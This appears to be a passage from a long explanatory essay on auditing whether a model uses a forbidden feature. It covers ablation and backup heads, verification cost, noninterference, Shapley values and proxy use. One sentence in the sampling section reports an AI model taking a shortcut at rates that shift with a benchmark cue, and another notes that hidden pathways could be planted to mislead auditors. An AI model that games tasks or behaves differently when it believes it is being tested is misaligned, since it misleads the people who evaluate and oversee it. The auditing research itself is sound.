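On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues used the method to rank the other 141 heads, eight of which are documented backups. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest, so guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after S was removed, without subtracting their effect before, scored 0.758.

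Because backups are rare, even a score of 0.941 leaves false alarms near the top of the list. Average precision, which falls when false alarms rank high, was 0.557 out of a maximum of 1.

The method also depends heavily on which heads are in the primary set. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for how much damage their removal did, the score fell to about 0.40. So an auditor who doesn't know any of the heads that carry an applicant's sex can't use the method to find their backups.

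The list of documented backups may be inaccurate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the four backups that behave most like name movers and found that three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present.

Evidence from other tasks is positive but weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, components with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected made circuits more complete than randomly chosen heads did.

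### What could take over and what did

Conditional co-ablation finds components that could take over, whether or not they contributed to the original output. In the permitted-first program, let S be P, the income path. Removing K has no effect while P is present, but once P is removed, K becomes active, and removing it as well turns the approval into a refusal. K therefore gets a high score, although the feature it carries, the man's sex, played no part in his approval.

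No combination of removals can uncover the hidden use if a method relies only on the resulting outputs, because the parallel, forbidden-first and permitted-first programs produce the same outputs under every combination.

The flag on K is a false alarm only about this approval. It is still useful if the auditor wants to know whether sex matters elsewhere, since a man with a low income would be approved through K. To distinguish use in this approval from use elsewhere, the auditor can follow the search with a freezing test, changing the man's sex while holding the other path at its actual value. When Gong and colleagues ran their freezing test on the eight highest-scoring heads, the margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

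Researchers can also turn a component down gradually. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* did this in four language models that judged whether statements were true, adjusting the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the adjustment, whereas a backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat and then rise. An ordinary ablation cannot show this pattern because it uses a single replacement value. The result supports the paper's view that the responses exist before any ablation.

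### The cost of searching

Without a primary set, the auditor has to search over combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Based on Gong and colleagues' timings, testing each set of removals on 48 prompts takes about a fiftieth of a second. At that speed, one GPU could test every pair in under four minutes and every triple in under three hours.

Testing every combination is infeasible for larger sets. The three name movers and their eight backups make a set of eleven, and testing all of the roughly 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> sets of that size would take about six million years. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads and runs more slowly, even testing the triples would take about a year. These figures count only whole heads, and searching over neurons, or over which components to freeze, adds many more combinations.

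Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for interactions. An auditor can narrow the search by grouping heads that seem to do the same job, as Wang and colleagues did when they found the backup name movers, but the result depends on grouping them correctly.

### A bound on missed components

Even testing components one at a time can take too much computation. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their method, AtP\*, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component, then patches only the highest-ranked ones to check.

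To bound what this might miss, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives the smallest θ for which they can say with, for example, 99% confidence that no remaining component has an effect larger than θ. This result has much of what a certificate needs, including a stated scope and a bound on error.

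However, it bounds only the effect of patching one component at a time. In the parallel program, each path has a true single effect of zero, so even a perfect bound would not flag either path. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that later components can compensate for a patch, and that their measure may then miss some contributions. Their bound also applies to each component separately, so effects that are each below θ could add up to a large one. And because they average effects over prompts, a component that matters for only a few prompts can go undetected.

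The sampling method also assumes that the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of the individual effects, which is false when components are redundant. Suppose each subset includes each path of the parallel program with probability p. Subsets that include A's path change the output only if they also include Q's, so their average effect is p, while subsets without A's path have no effect. The method therefore estimates A's effect as p instead of 0. Kramár and colleagues treat this kind of difference as a bias, but an auditor could treat it as a sign of redundancy. The difference shrinks quickly as the number of interchangeable components grows. With eleven of them, the estimate is p<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand even if each subset contains half of all components.

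### Unnatural activations

A common objection to all these interventions is that they put the network into states it never reaches by itself, so its behaviour there may reveal little about normal use. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. It can delete information the model needed, or *spoof* later components by feeding them false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On the indirect-object task, this did 11.1% as much damage for the median component as setting the output to zero, and 33% as much as using its average.

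Spoofing is therefore a serious problem when showing that a component matters. It matters less for a certificate, because it usually makes effects look larger and so produces false alarms. Li and Janson's method doesn't solve the auditor's main problem, since a backup can still hide the loss of a component even when the replacement is well chosen.

Interventions can also activate *hidden pathways*, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines as parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect behaviour under intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in language models to test whether they would mislead researchers. On a task involving gender, 81–100% of the successes of a method that searches for the best direction to intervene on came mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified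 GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. Ordinary training may therefore produce few such pathways, but a developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could add them.

Freezing creates unnatural states by design. This is harmless in the forbidden-first program, because the code defines the output for every combination of values. In a neural network, a change in output after freezing could come from the unnatural state itself. Comparing the result with the effect of freezing random components, as Gong and colleagues did, gives some protection against this error.

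### More than one valid circuit

Many different circuits can reproduce a model's decisions, so checking one of them for the forbidden feature may not show whether the model used it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and listed all its possible circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations as logic gates per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's internal values.

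The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Redundancy is a problem for certificates because a circuit can match a model's behaviour while omitting a path that uses the forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues prove that a matching circuit can include only one connection from each OR gate. In the parallel program, either the income path or the sex path alone reproduces the approval of the man with a high income. An auditor who saw only the income circuit would have an accurate account of how the program could have reached its decision, but would not learn that the sex path could also have produced it.

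A certificate should therefore not rest on a single circuit that leaves the feature out. It can instead report which components the auditor removed or froze, what values replaced them, and which decisions changed. Those results don't depend on which circuit the auditor prefers.

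## Does testing every possible input settle the question?

Testing every possible input shows whether a feature ever changes a model's output, no matter how much redundancy the model contains, but not how the model computes that output. Most models also have too many possible inputs to test them all.

A test of one decision can miss a feature because other features were enough to produce the same result. In *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) use sufficient reasons (minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a decision) to distinguish three properties.

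- A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for it.
- It is *necessary* for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason for it.
- It is *useful* to a model if changing it alone would change the output for at least one possible input.

Relevance and necessity concern a single decision, while usefulness concerns the whole model. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a feature is necessary for a decision exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision, which is but-for dependence. They also prove that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant to some decision, and exactly when it is necessary for some decision. A feature that is not useful therefore satisfies noninterference, because changing it alone never changes a decision.

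### Lisa's hometown

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a college that admits applicants with good grades (G) if they also pass the entrance exam (E), are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R):

(G and E) or (G and M) or (G and R).

Sex and hometown are the forbidden features.

| Applicant | G | E | M | R | Admitted? | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
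| Lisa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | {G, E} and {G, R} |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | {G, M} and {G, R} |
| Scott | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | {G, M} |
| Heather | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | {G, R} |
| Nancy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | {not E, not M, not R} |

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision *biased* if changing only forbidden features could change it, and a classifier *biased* if it makes at least one biased decision. Lisa's admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result guarantee it.

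Bob's admission is biased, but an auditor could easily miss this. If we change only his hometown, the college still admits him, because he is male. If we change only his sex, it still admits him, because of his hometown. If we change both, his application matches that of Nancy, whom the college rejects. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) gives the formula "(x or y) and z" as an example of the same effect.

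Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a forbidden feature. If a sufficient reason contains no forbidden feature, it guarantees the decision whatever the applicant's sex and hometown. Conversely, if the permitted features together guarantee the decision, some minimal set of them is a sufficient reason. Bob's two sufficient reasons contain different forbidden features, so changing only one forbidden feature does not change his decision.

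Lisa's decision passes this test because of {G, E}, but her other sufficient reason, {G, R}, contains her hometown. Darwiche and Hirth prove that such a reason guarantees a biased decision for somebody else.

1. A sufficient reason is minimal, so without R, good grades alone do not guarantee admission. The college must therefore refuse some possible applicant with good grades.
2. This applicant does not come from a rich hometown, because the college admits everyone who has both G and R.
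3. If we change only this applicant's hometown, she has both G and R, and the college admits her.
4. The college therefore treats two applicants differently although they differ only in their hometowns.

In this example, the refused applicant is Nancy, and changing her hometown makes her features the same as Heather's. The argument works for any classifier. If a reason contains several forbidden features, we drop them all in the first step and change them together in the third.

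An auditor can therefore sometimes use one unbiased decision to prove that a classifier is biased, but only with a full list of that decision's sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Hirth warn that some algorithms leave out reasons that are logically redundant. For the rule "(X and Z) or (Y and not Z)", an applicant with all three features has the sufficient reasons {X, Z} and {X, Y}. An algorithm may return only {X, Z}. If Y is the forbidden feature, the algorithm has left out the only reason that contains it.

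### What a test of all inputs can establish

Some possible inputs switch off the alternative routes, as a low income does in the parallel, forbidden-first and permitted-first programs. A test of every possible input can't miss a useful feature, because a useful feature, by definition, changes some output.

The auditor only needs to test changes to one forbidden feature at a time, because if no single change ever alters an output, no combination of changes does either. Any change to several features is a series of single changes, so if the output differs at the end, it must have changed at one of the steps. For example, we can get from Bob to Nancy by changing his hometown, which gives Scott, and then his sex. The college admits Bob and Scott but not Nancy, so changing sex alone alters a decision.

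If the test shows that a feature is not useful, fixing that feature at one value would not change the model's output for any input. A lender whose model passed this test for sex could enter "female" on every form without changing any decision.

The rules may still mention the feature. An example formula from Capdevielle and Cifuentes can be restated as two lending rules: women with debts need a guarantor, and men with debts need a guarantor. Together they require a guarantor from anyone with debts, so sex is not useful, even though it appears in both rules.

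Capdevielle and Cifuentes propose measuring how often a useful feature matters by counting the inputs for which it is necessary. The college's four features have 16 combinations. Hometown is necessary for two of them (Nancy and Heather), and sex for two (Nancy and Scott). Bob's decision is also biased, although neither feature is necessary for it, which brings the number of biased decisions to four. In decision trees they trained on the Adult Income dataset, a standard benchmark, race had one of the lowest counts. However, even a low count means that the feature is necessary for some inputs. The count also gives every possible combination equal weight, including those that hardly ever occur, so it does not measure how many real applicants are affected.

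### The cost of checking every input

A form with 40 yes/no fields has about a trillion combinations. At a million tests per second, trying them all takes about 13 days. With 60 fields it takes about 36,000 years.

An auditor who can read the model may be able to replace this brute-force search with a faster method, depending on the kind of model and the question.

| Question about a feature | Decision trees | Rules like the college's | Neural networks |
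|---|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary for this decision? | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Is it relevant to this decision? | Fast | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-hard | In Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |
| Is it useful anywhere? | Fast | NP-complete | In NP |

"Fast" means the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The table assumes that each feature has a limited number of possible values. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. The Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> problems include all NP problems, and computer scientists believe the hardest Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> problems are harder than any in NP, because checking a proposed answer may itself require a search.

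Checking necessity is fast for all three because the auditor only has to run the model once for each alternative value of the feature. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, studied relevance because auditors may want to know whether a sensitive feature can appear in any explanation of a decision. They found that relevance is computationally hard to decide even for *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give a fast method for decision trees, but the problem is NP-complete for free binary decision diagrams, a more compact relative of trees in which branches can merge.

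To check usefulness, the auditor can fix sex as male in one copy of the model and female in another, and ask whether the two copies are equivalent. A pair of applicants who differ only in sex and receive different decisions proves that the copies are not equivalent. To certify non-use, the auditor has to show that no such pair exists. For rules like the college's, this problem is coNP-complete, so in some cases there is probably no short proof.

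For these rules, determining whether a feature is relevant to a single decision is harder in theory than determining whether it is useful across all decisions. An auditor who wants to certify the whole model can skip the question of relevance.

Another option is to convert the model into a form that makes these questions easy to answer. Darwiche and Hirth use a kind of logical circuit that lets them compute a compact representation of all the sufficient reasons for a decision in time proportional to the circuit's size. Researchers have converted some types of neural network into such circuits, but the circuit may be far larger than the original model.

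### How far verification of neural networks scales

Formal verification tools search for a counterexample without listing all the inputs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) studies networks built from logic gates. It writes two copies of the network as one logical formula, which is true only if their inputs differ in the sensitive features, nearly match in the others, and lead to different decisions. If a solver proves that nothing can make the formula true, no such pair of inputs exists. The formula also includes a confidence threshold, so the certificate does not cover low-confidence decisions.

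For ordinary networks, *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that runs a network on a real input, records the path the computation takes, and uses a solver to find inputs that would take a different path. PyFair can verify that no discriminatory pair exists if it describes the network exactly and explores every path. The main obstacle is the number of paths. If each of 100 neurons can be on or off, there are up to 2<sup>100</sup> paths.

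Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, use a method that takes less computation, *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single input. In their small example, the protected feature x<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 8, and another feature x<sub>2</sub> lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes x<sub>1</sub> + 6x<sub>2</sub> and another x<sub>1</sub> − 6x<sub>2</sub>, and both replace negative results with 0. Each neuron's value is therefore between 0 and 14. The output is 1 minus a tenth of the two neurons' sum, so the method gives it a lower bound of −1.8 and an upper bound of 1.

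The true minimum output is −0.6, because the two neurons can't both reach 14 for the same input. The computed range contains every possible output, but also some impossible ones. Suppose we replaced the 1 in the output formula with 2, and the network approved anyone with an output of at least 0. The output would never fall below 0.4, so the network would approve everyone. But the computed range would run from −0.8 to 2, so the method could not certify this. A certificate from interval bound propagation is reliable, but failing to get one doesn't show that the feature matters.

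Ma and colleagues use tighter ranges of this kind to repair biased networks. They adjust the network until its decision for each applicant in a chosen set provably stays the same whatever the protected feature is. Averaged over four benchmark datasets, this improved fairness across the entire input space by 93.16% relative to the original networks, compared with 72.67% for the best earlier method. However, the proof covers only the chosen applicants and others who match them on the remaining features, while a certificate of noninterference has to cover the entire input space. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) calls the first kind of guarantee local and the second global.

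None of this comes close to verifying a large language model. PyFair's developers list Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, as future work. Language models also have far more possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different ten-word prompts.

### Auditing from the outside

An auditor can often only submit inputs to a model and observe its outputs. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues studied this situation for websites in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014). They asked, for example, whether Google used particular information about a visitor to choose advertisements.

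Computer security researchers define noninterference for systems that may remember earlier inputs. They divide a system's inputs and outputs into *high* (sensitive) and *low*. The system has noninterference if any two sequences of inputs with the same low parts produce the same low outputs. For the lender, the sex field is a high input, and the rest of the form and the decision are low.

Tschantz and colleagues prove that no black-box analysis can soundly declare noninterference, because any analysis that ever declares it will also declare it for some system that lacks it. Suppose an auditor submits a series of applications to a lender's website, starting with a woman's, and concludes that sex made no difference. Another lender's system could give the same answers to this series, but decide the next application after it differently if the first applicant had been a man. The auditor would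 wrongly reach the same conclusion about that system. Submitting a man's application at the end would not help, because the system has already received its first application and the auditor can't reset it.

The same problem arises when an auditor tries to show that a model did use the feature. If the auditor resubmits an application with the applicant's sex changed and gets a different answer, the lender may have changed its rules between the two submissions. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no black-box analysis can soundly declare interference either.

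These theorems don't rule out exhaustive testing of a fixed function. If a lender provides a frozen copy of its model that treats each application separately, the auditor can try every possible input, if there are few enough. This doesn't require seeing the code, but the auditor needs good grounds for believing that the copy keeps no memory and matches the model in use. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, or that its developer updates during the audit, doesn't meet these conditions.

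Auditors who have only the live system can still use statistics. Tschantz and colleagues prove that interference exists exactly when the high inputs can have a causal effect on the low outputs while the low inputs stay fixed. An auditor can therefore assign the sensitive value at random, as in a medical trial, and test whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a study by Sweeney, which found that searches for typically Black names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrested". This approach can give strong evidence that a system uses a feature, but they left detecting noninterference, the absence of any such effect, to future work.

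### What sampling can show

With a frozen copy but too many possible inputs, the auditor can test a random sample. The bound given earlier for 1,000 applications comes from a short calculation. If a change of sex would change a share p of all decisions, n independent tests will show no change with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n.

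If 3,000 tests produce no change, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the share of inputs that would produce one is below about 0.1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million tests.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the applications. Suppose the model uses sex only for applicants from one village, who submit one application in 100,000. A sample of 3,000 would have a 97% chance of including none of them. The auditor's statement would be true of all applications taken together but badly wrong about the village's. The bound also requires independent draws, so thirty slightly edited versions of each of 100 applications don't count as 3,000 tests.

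Language models are also harder to test because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Tschantz and colleagues also define a probabilistic version of noninterference, which requires that the sensitive input not change the probability of any output. The auditor then has to compare rates, and small differences are hard to detect. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut 57% of the time without the line about a benchmark and 53% of the time with it. With 1,000 runs of each prompt, the margin of error on such a difference would be about 4.4 percentage points, so the auditor could not rule out an effect of zero or of eight points.

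### Opposite objections that cancel

Even if an auditor has tested every input and found that changing the forbidden feature never changes the output, the feature may still have contributed to the outputs. In the cancelling program, Billy rejects the firm's religious candidates and Cindy rejects the rest, so religion causes every rejection even though the outcome never depends on it.

Researchers who study fairness with causal models often use *counterfactual fairness*, which in its basic form requires that the output would have been the same had a protected feature been different. A later version forbids only dependence along *unfair paths*. It might, for example, allow religion to affect hiring through a candidate's choice of degree but not through a recruiter's prejudice. The firm meets both versions.

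Beckers proposes a standard based on actual causation instead. Under it, a model is fair if the protected feature does not, in any possible situation, cause the output through a network of variables made up entirely of unfair paths. The firm fails this standard because being religious guarantees a candidate's rejection through Billy, whatever Cindy does, while being non-religious would not.

If every path from the feature to the output is unfair, Beckers's standard is stricter than noninterference. Dependence on a single feature is enough for actual causation, so any model that fails the test of all inputs also fails Beckers's standard. The cancelling program passes the test of all inputs but fails Beckers's standard.

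The two standards differ only because of the intermediate steps. Beckers also proves that if a causal model has no intermediate variables and no input causes another, a feature is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a sufficient reason. If we leave out Billy and Cindy and describe the firm only by its inputs and outputs, his standard agrees with Darwiche and Hirth's definition of an unbiased classifier, and the firm passes.

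The best argument for Beckers's standard is that it matches the rejected candidate's complaint. Billy turned him down for being religious, and it is little comfort that Cindy would have turned him down if he had not been. The balance between them is also fragile, because if Cindy left, the firm would immediately start hiring only non-religious people. Beckers makes a related point about a fire that sets off a building's sprinklers. The building survives with or without the fire, but if there is a fire, its survival depends on the sprinklers working.

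But the standard also rules out some arrangements that seem harmless. One example is the lender that requires a guarantor from women with debts and, under a separate rule, from men with debts. If it refuses a woman who has debts and no guarantor, she fails the rule for women, just as the religious candidate fails with Billy. If we represent each rule by its own variable, her sex is a cause of the refusal under Beckers's definition. Yet the requirement is the same for men and women, and few people would call the result unfair. The hiring decision seems wrong because the recruiters are prejudiced, and the equations don't represent their prejudice.

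Corrections raise a similar problem. Suppose a model would refuse every woman, but a later step always detects and reverses the refusal, so sex never changes a decision. By Beckers's standard, the model is still unfair, because being male guarantees that applicants won't be refused for their sex, whether or not the correction works, and being female does not. That verdict is a reasonable warning if the correction might fail, but less so if the correction is a fixed line of code.

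The standard is also hard to apply because Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, and even exhaustive testing from the outside cannot replace that knowledge. Beckers leaves probabilistic versions to future work.

A developer who has established noninterference can avoid most of this dispute by replacing the feature with a fixed value before the model receives it. This changes no decision, and the applicant's actual value can no longer cause anything through that input. If the firm told its recruiters that every candidate was religious, Billy would still reject them all, but no longer because of their own religion. He might still guess a candidate's religion from the rest of the application.

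## What if other inputs carry the same information?

If other inputs carry the same information as the forbidden feature, a model that uses the feature and a model that ignores it can agree on every real case. In the earlier example of the lender's records, every man has a high income and every woman a low one, so A and Q are always equal. A model that copies A, one that copies Q and one that averages the two therefore agree on the score of every applicant on file.

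| Score | Woman, low income | Man, high income | Man, low income | Woman, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (A + Q)/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Nobody in the records belongs in the last two columns, so the lender can't use accuracy to choose among the three models. Their outputs differ only on inputs that never occur.

The result of an ablation therefore depends on whether the auditor is willing to use such inputs. Flipping the man's sex while keeping his income lowers the first model's score by 1, the second's by 0 and the third's by 1/2, but it requires scoring a woman with a high income. An auditor who prefers realistic inputs might instead replace his sex with that of a random applicant who has the same income. The replacement is always "male", so no score changes, and even the model that reads only sex passes. Retraining without the sex field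 doesn't distinguish the models either, because the new model has to rely on income and makes the same predictions whatever the old one relied on.

Real features rarely carry exactly the same information, but strong correlation causes similar problems. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and include every feature. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, for example, SHAP can rank either one as the main factor, depending on the random seed used in training.

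One proposed remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and ranks interchangeable features as tied. But this average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, rather than the particular model used to assess applicants.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

The choice between realistic and unrealistic inputs also arises for Shapley values. *Interventional* values fill in the missing features from all the records. *Conditional* values, which some papers call observational, use only the records that match the known features. If we know only that the applicant is a man, the interventional method gives him a low income half the time, while the conditional method always gives him a high one.

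For the man with a high income, with half the records from men and half from women, sex gets these scores:

| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Q | 0 | 1/4 |
| (A + Q)/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against conditional values using essentially the example in the second row, where the model never reads sex. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the values entered into the algorithm. Sex and income may be related among real people, but an auditor can enter a different sex and leave the income field alone. They say that to learn what the algorithm does with an input, we should set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. SHAP's developers had justified it with conditional values and computed interventional ones only as an approximation,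 but in Janzing and colleagues' view the interventional values are the right quantity.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) gives a formula for the unwanted credit. If a model f reads only Q, the conditional score of A is

½ · (E[f | A = a] − E[f]),

which is half the difference between the average output for applicants of that sex and the average for everyone. The features need not agree perfectly, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also shows. If income matched sex for 90% of applicants, the man's sex would still score 0.2. In a region where men earned less than women, the same model would give his sex a negative score.

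In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional values. They argue that interventional values assume uncorrelated features, and that this assumption can produce incorrect explanations and hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive attributes.

The lender's three models show why the assumption matters. Let u be a model's score for a man with a low income and w its score for a woman with a high income. If the model scores the two real kinds of applicant as in the table, the interventional value of sex for the man with a high income is (1 + u − w)/4. This value depends only on the model's scores for two kinds of applicant who never apply. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* gives a continuous version of this example, in which two features are always equal and a developer can manipulate the SHAP values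 without changing any real prediction.

A model can depend implicitly on a feature it never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. They left out body mass index (BMI), which got no interventional credit but some conditional credit because it correlates with features the model did use. Conditional values could similarly reveal that a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature its developers had excluded, although Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find inputs that stand in for that feature.

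They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. In a test with loan data, they replaced applicants' features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because its top features were ones the model used. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. The aim there was to learn about the genes rather than the particular model.

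*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an "indirect influence" debate over whether a feature should get credit when the model uses only other inputs related to it. Its example is redlining, where a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Anyone worried about redlining wants indirect influence to count. Conditional Shapley values do count it, but they require a second model of how the features are related, which may itself be wrong.

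The two kinds of value bear on different senses of "use". Interventional values concern whether the output depends on the field itself, although Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a zero does not guarantee that the output is insensitive to it. Conditional values concern whether the output carries information about sex. An auditor can't tell from them whether the model exploited that information, since a lender that considered only income, for good reasons, would get the same 1/4. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, use interventional values by default, so a feature that the model never reads scores zero however many proxies the model relies on.

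### Proxy use inside a program

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for proxies among a model's intermediate results. They start with the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for inferring from customers' shopping which of them were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. They describe four versions of such a retailer.

1. *Explicit use.* The retailer takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription data and advertises baby products accordingly.
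2. *Inferred use.* It advertises to customers who have bought certain products, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion, that together predict pregnancy.
3. *No use.* It chooses customers by a combination of purchases that has nothing to do with pregnancy, although it could have inferred pregnancy from their shopping.
4. *Masked use.* It infers pregnancy as in the second version, but also advertises to customers who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements.

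An experiment that changes the pregnancy record detects only explicit use. Comparing the advertisements that pregnant and other customers receive also detects inferred use, but not masked use. Suppose half the customers in each group look at advertisements, and the retailer sends advertisements only to the pregnant customers who look and the other customers who don't. Half of each group then receives them, so the comparison shows no difference.

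Datta and colleagues say that a program makes *proxy use* of a protected attribute if some intermediate result predicts the attribute and changing that result alone could change the output. In the masked version, that result is whether the customer bought the telltale products.

A proxy and the attribute it stands in for must each predict the other. A customer's whole purchase history may predict pregnancy, but pregnancy doesn't predict the whole history, so the history is not a proxy. Without this condition, almost any model with enough inputs would count as using almost any attribute.

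Since proxies are seldom perfect, they also define two quantities. The *association* between an intermediate result X and the attribute Z is

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z).

Here H measures uncertainty (entropy), and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Z. The association is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if X and Z are independent. The *influence* of X is the probability that the output changes when we replace X with its value for another randomly chosen person. An auditor sets a threshold for association and another for influence, and X counts as proxy use if it reaches both.

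### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

This definition requires access to the program. Datta and colleagues considered whether a definition could instead use only the function a model computes, and set out four conditions that such a definition should meet.

- **Explicit use.** If Z is an input and changing it can change the output, the model uses Z.
- **Preprocessing.** Suppose a model uses Z, and one of its inputs always equals some function of the others. If the model computes that input for itself, it still uses Z.
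- **Dummy.** Adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference to whether the model uses Z.
- **Independence.** If the model's inputs are statistically independent of Z, it does not use Z.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but the paper proves that no such definition can satisfy all four. Let X and Z be independent coin flips, and let Y = X xor Z.

1. The model "Y xor Z" uses Z, by explicit use.
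2. If we give it X as an extra input that it ignores, it still uses Z, by the dummy condition.
3. If the model computes Y from X and Z for itself, it still uses Z, by preprocessing.
4. The model now computes "(X xor Z) xor Z", which always equals X. Z has no effect on the output, so we can remove it, and by the dummy condition the model still uses Z.
5. What remains is a model that simply outputs X. X is independent of Z, so by the independence condition the model does not use Z.

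Z cancels out here, much as religion does in the cancelling program. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying their definition to the program's text. By that definition, "(X xor Z) xor Z" uses Z, because changing only the second Z changes the output, while "X" does not use Z, even though it computes the same function. The cancelling program likewise uses religion, because Billy's objection reveals the candidate's religion and changing that objection alone could change the outcome. It also uses religion by Beckers's standard.

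A company could therefore remove a violation by simplifying its code, without changing any decisions. That makes little sense if the rule concerns only outcomes, though it is acceptable if the rule concerns how the company reaches its decisions.

### Detecting and repairing proxy use

The detection algorithm measures the association and influence of each sub-expression in a program. Datta and colleagues prove that it finds every instance of proxy use above the thresholds and reports nothing else. An empty report is therefore a kind of certificate for a given program, population, set of thresholds and way of dividing up the program. It also depends on the company not trying to evade detection and on the auditor having data on the protected attribute. The algorithm mainly tests single terms, so it can miss many weak proxies that together have a large influence.

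Some proxies are acceptable, so a person has to judge each case. In a model that predicted which students would get poor grades, low study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues considered this use appropriate because study time is clearly relevant to grades. If the person rejects a proxy, the repair algorithm replaces part of the program with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. The repaired program provably contains no rejected proxy use above the thresholds.

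Datta and colleagues tested these methods on decision trees, random forests and linear models, and left deep networks to future work. Their software also handles rule lists. A neural network can be written in the same programming language, but the program would be far too large to search. The number of ways to divide a program can grow exponentially with its size, as it does for logistic regression. A proxy may also be spread across many terms that each have little influence alone.

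### Withholding the feature

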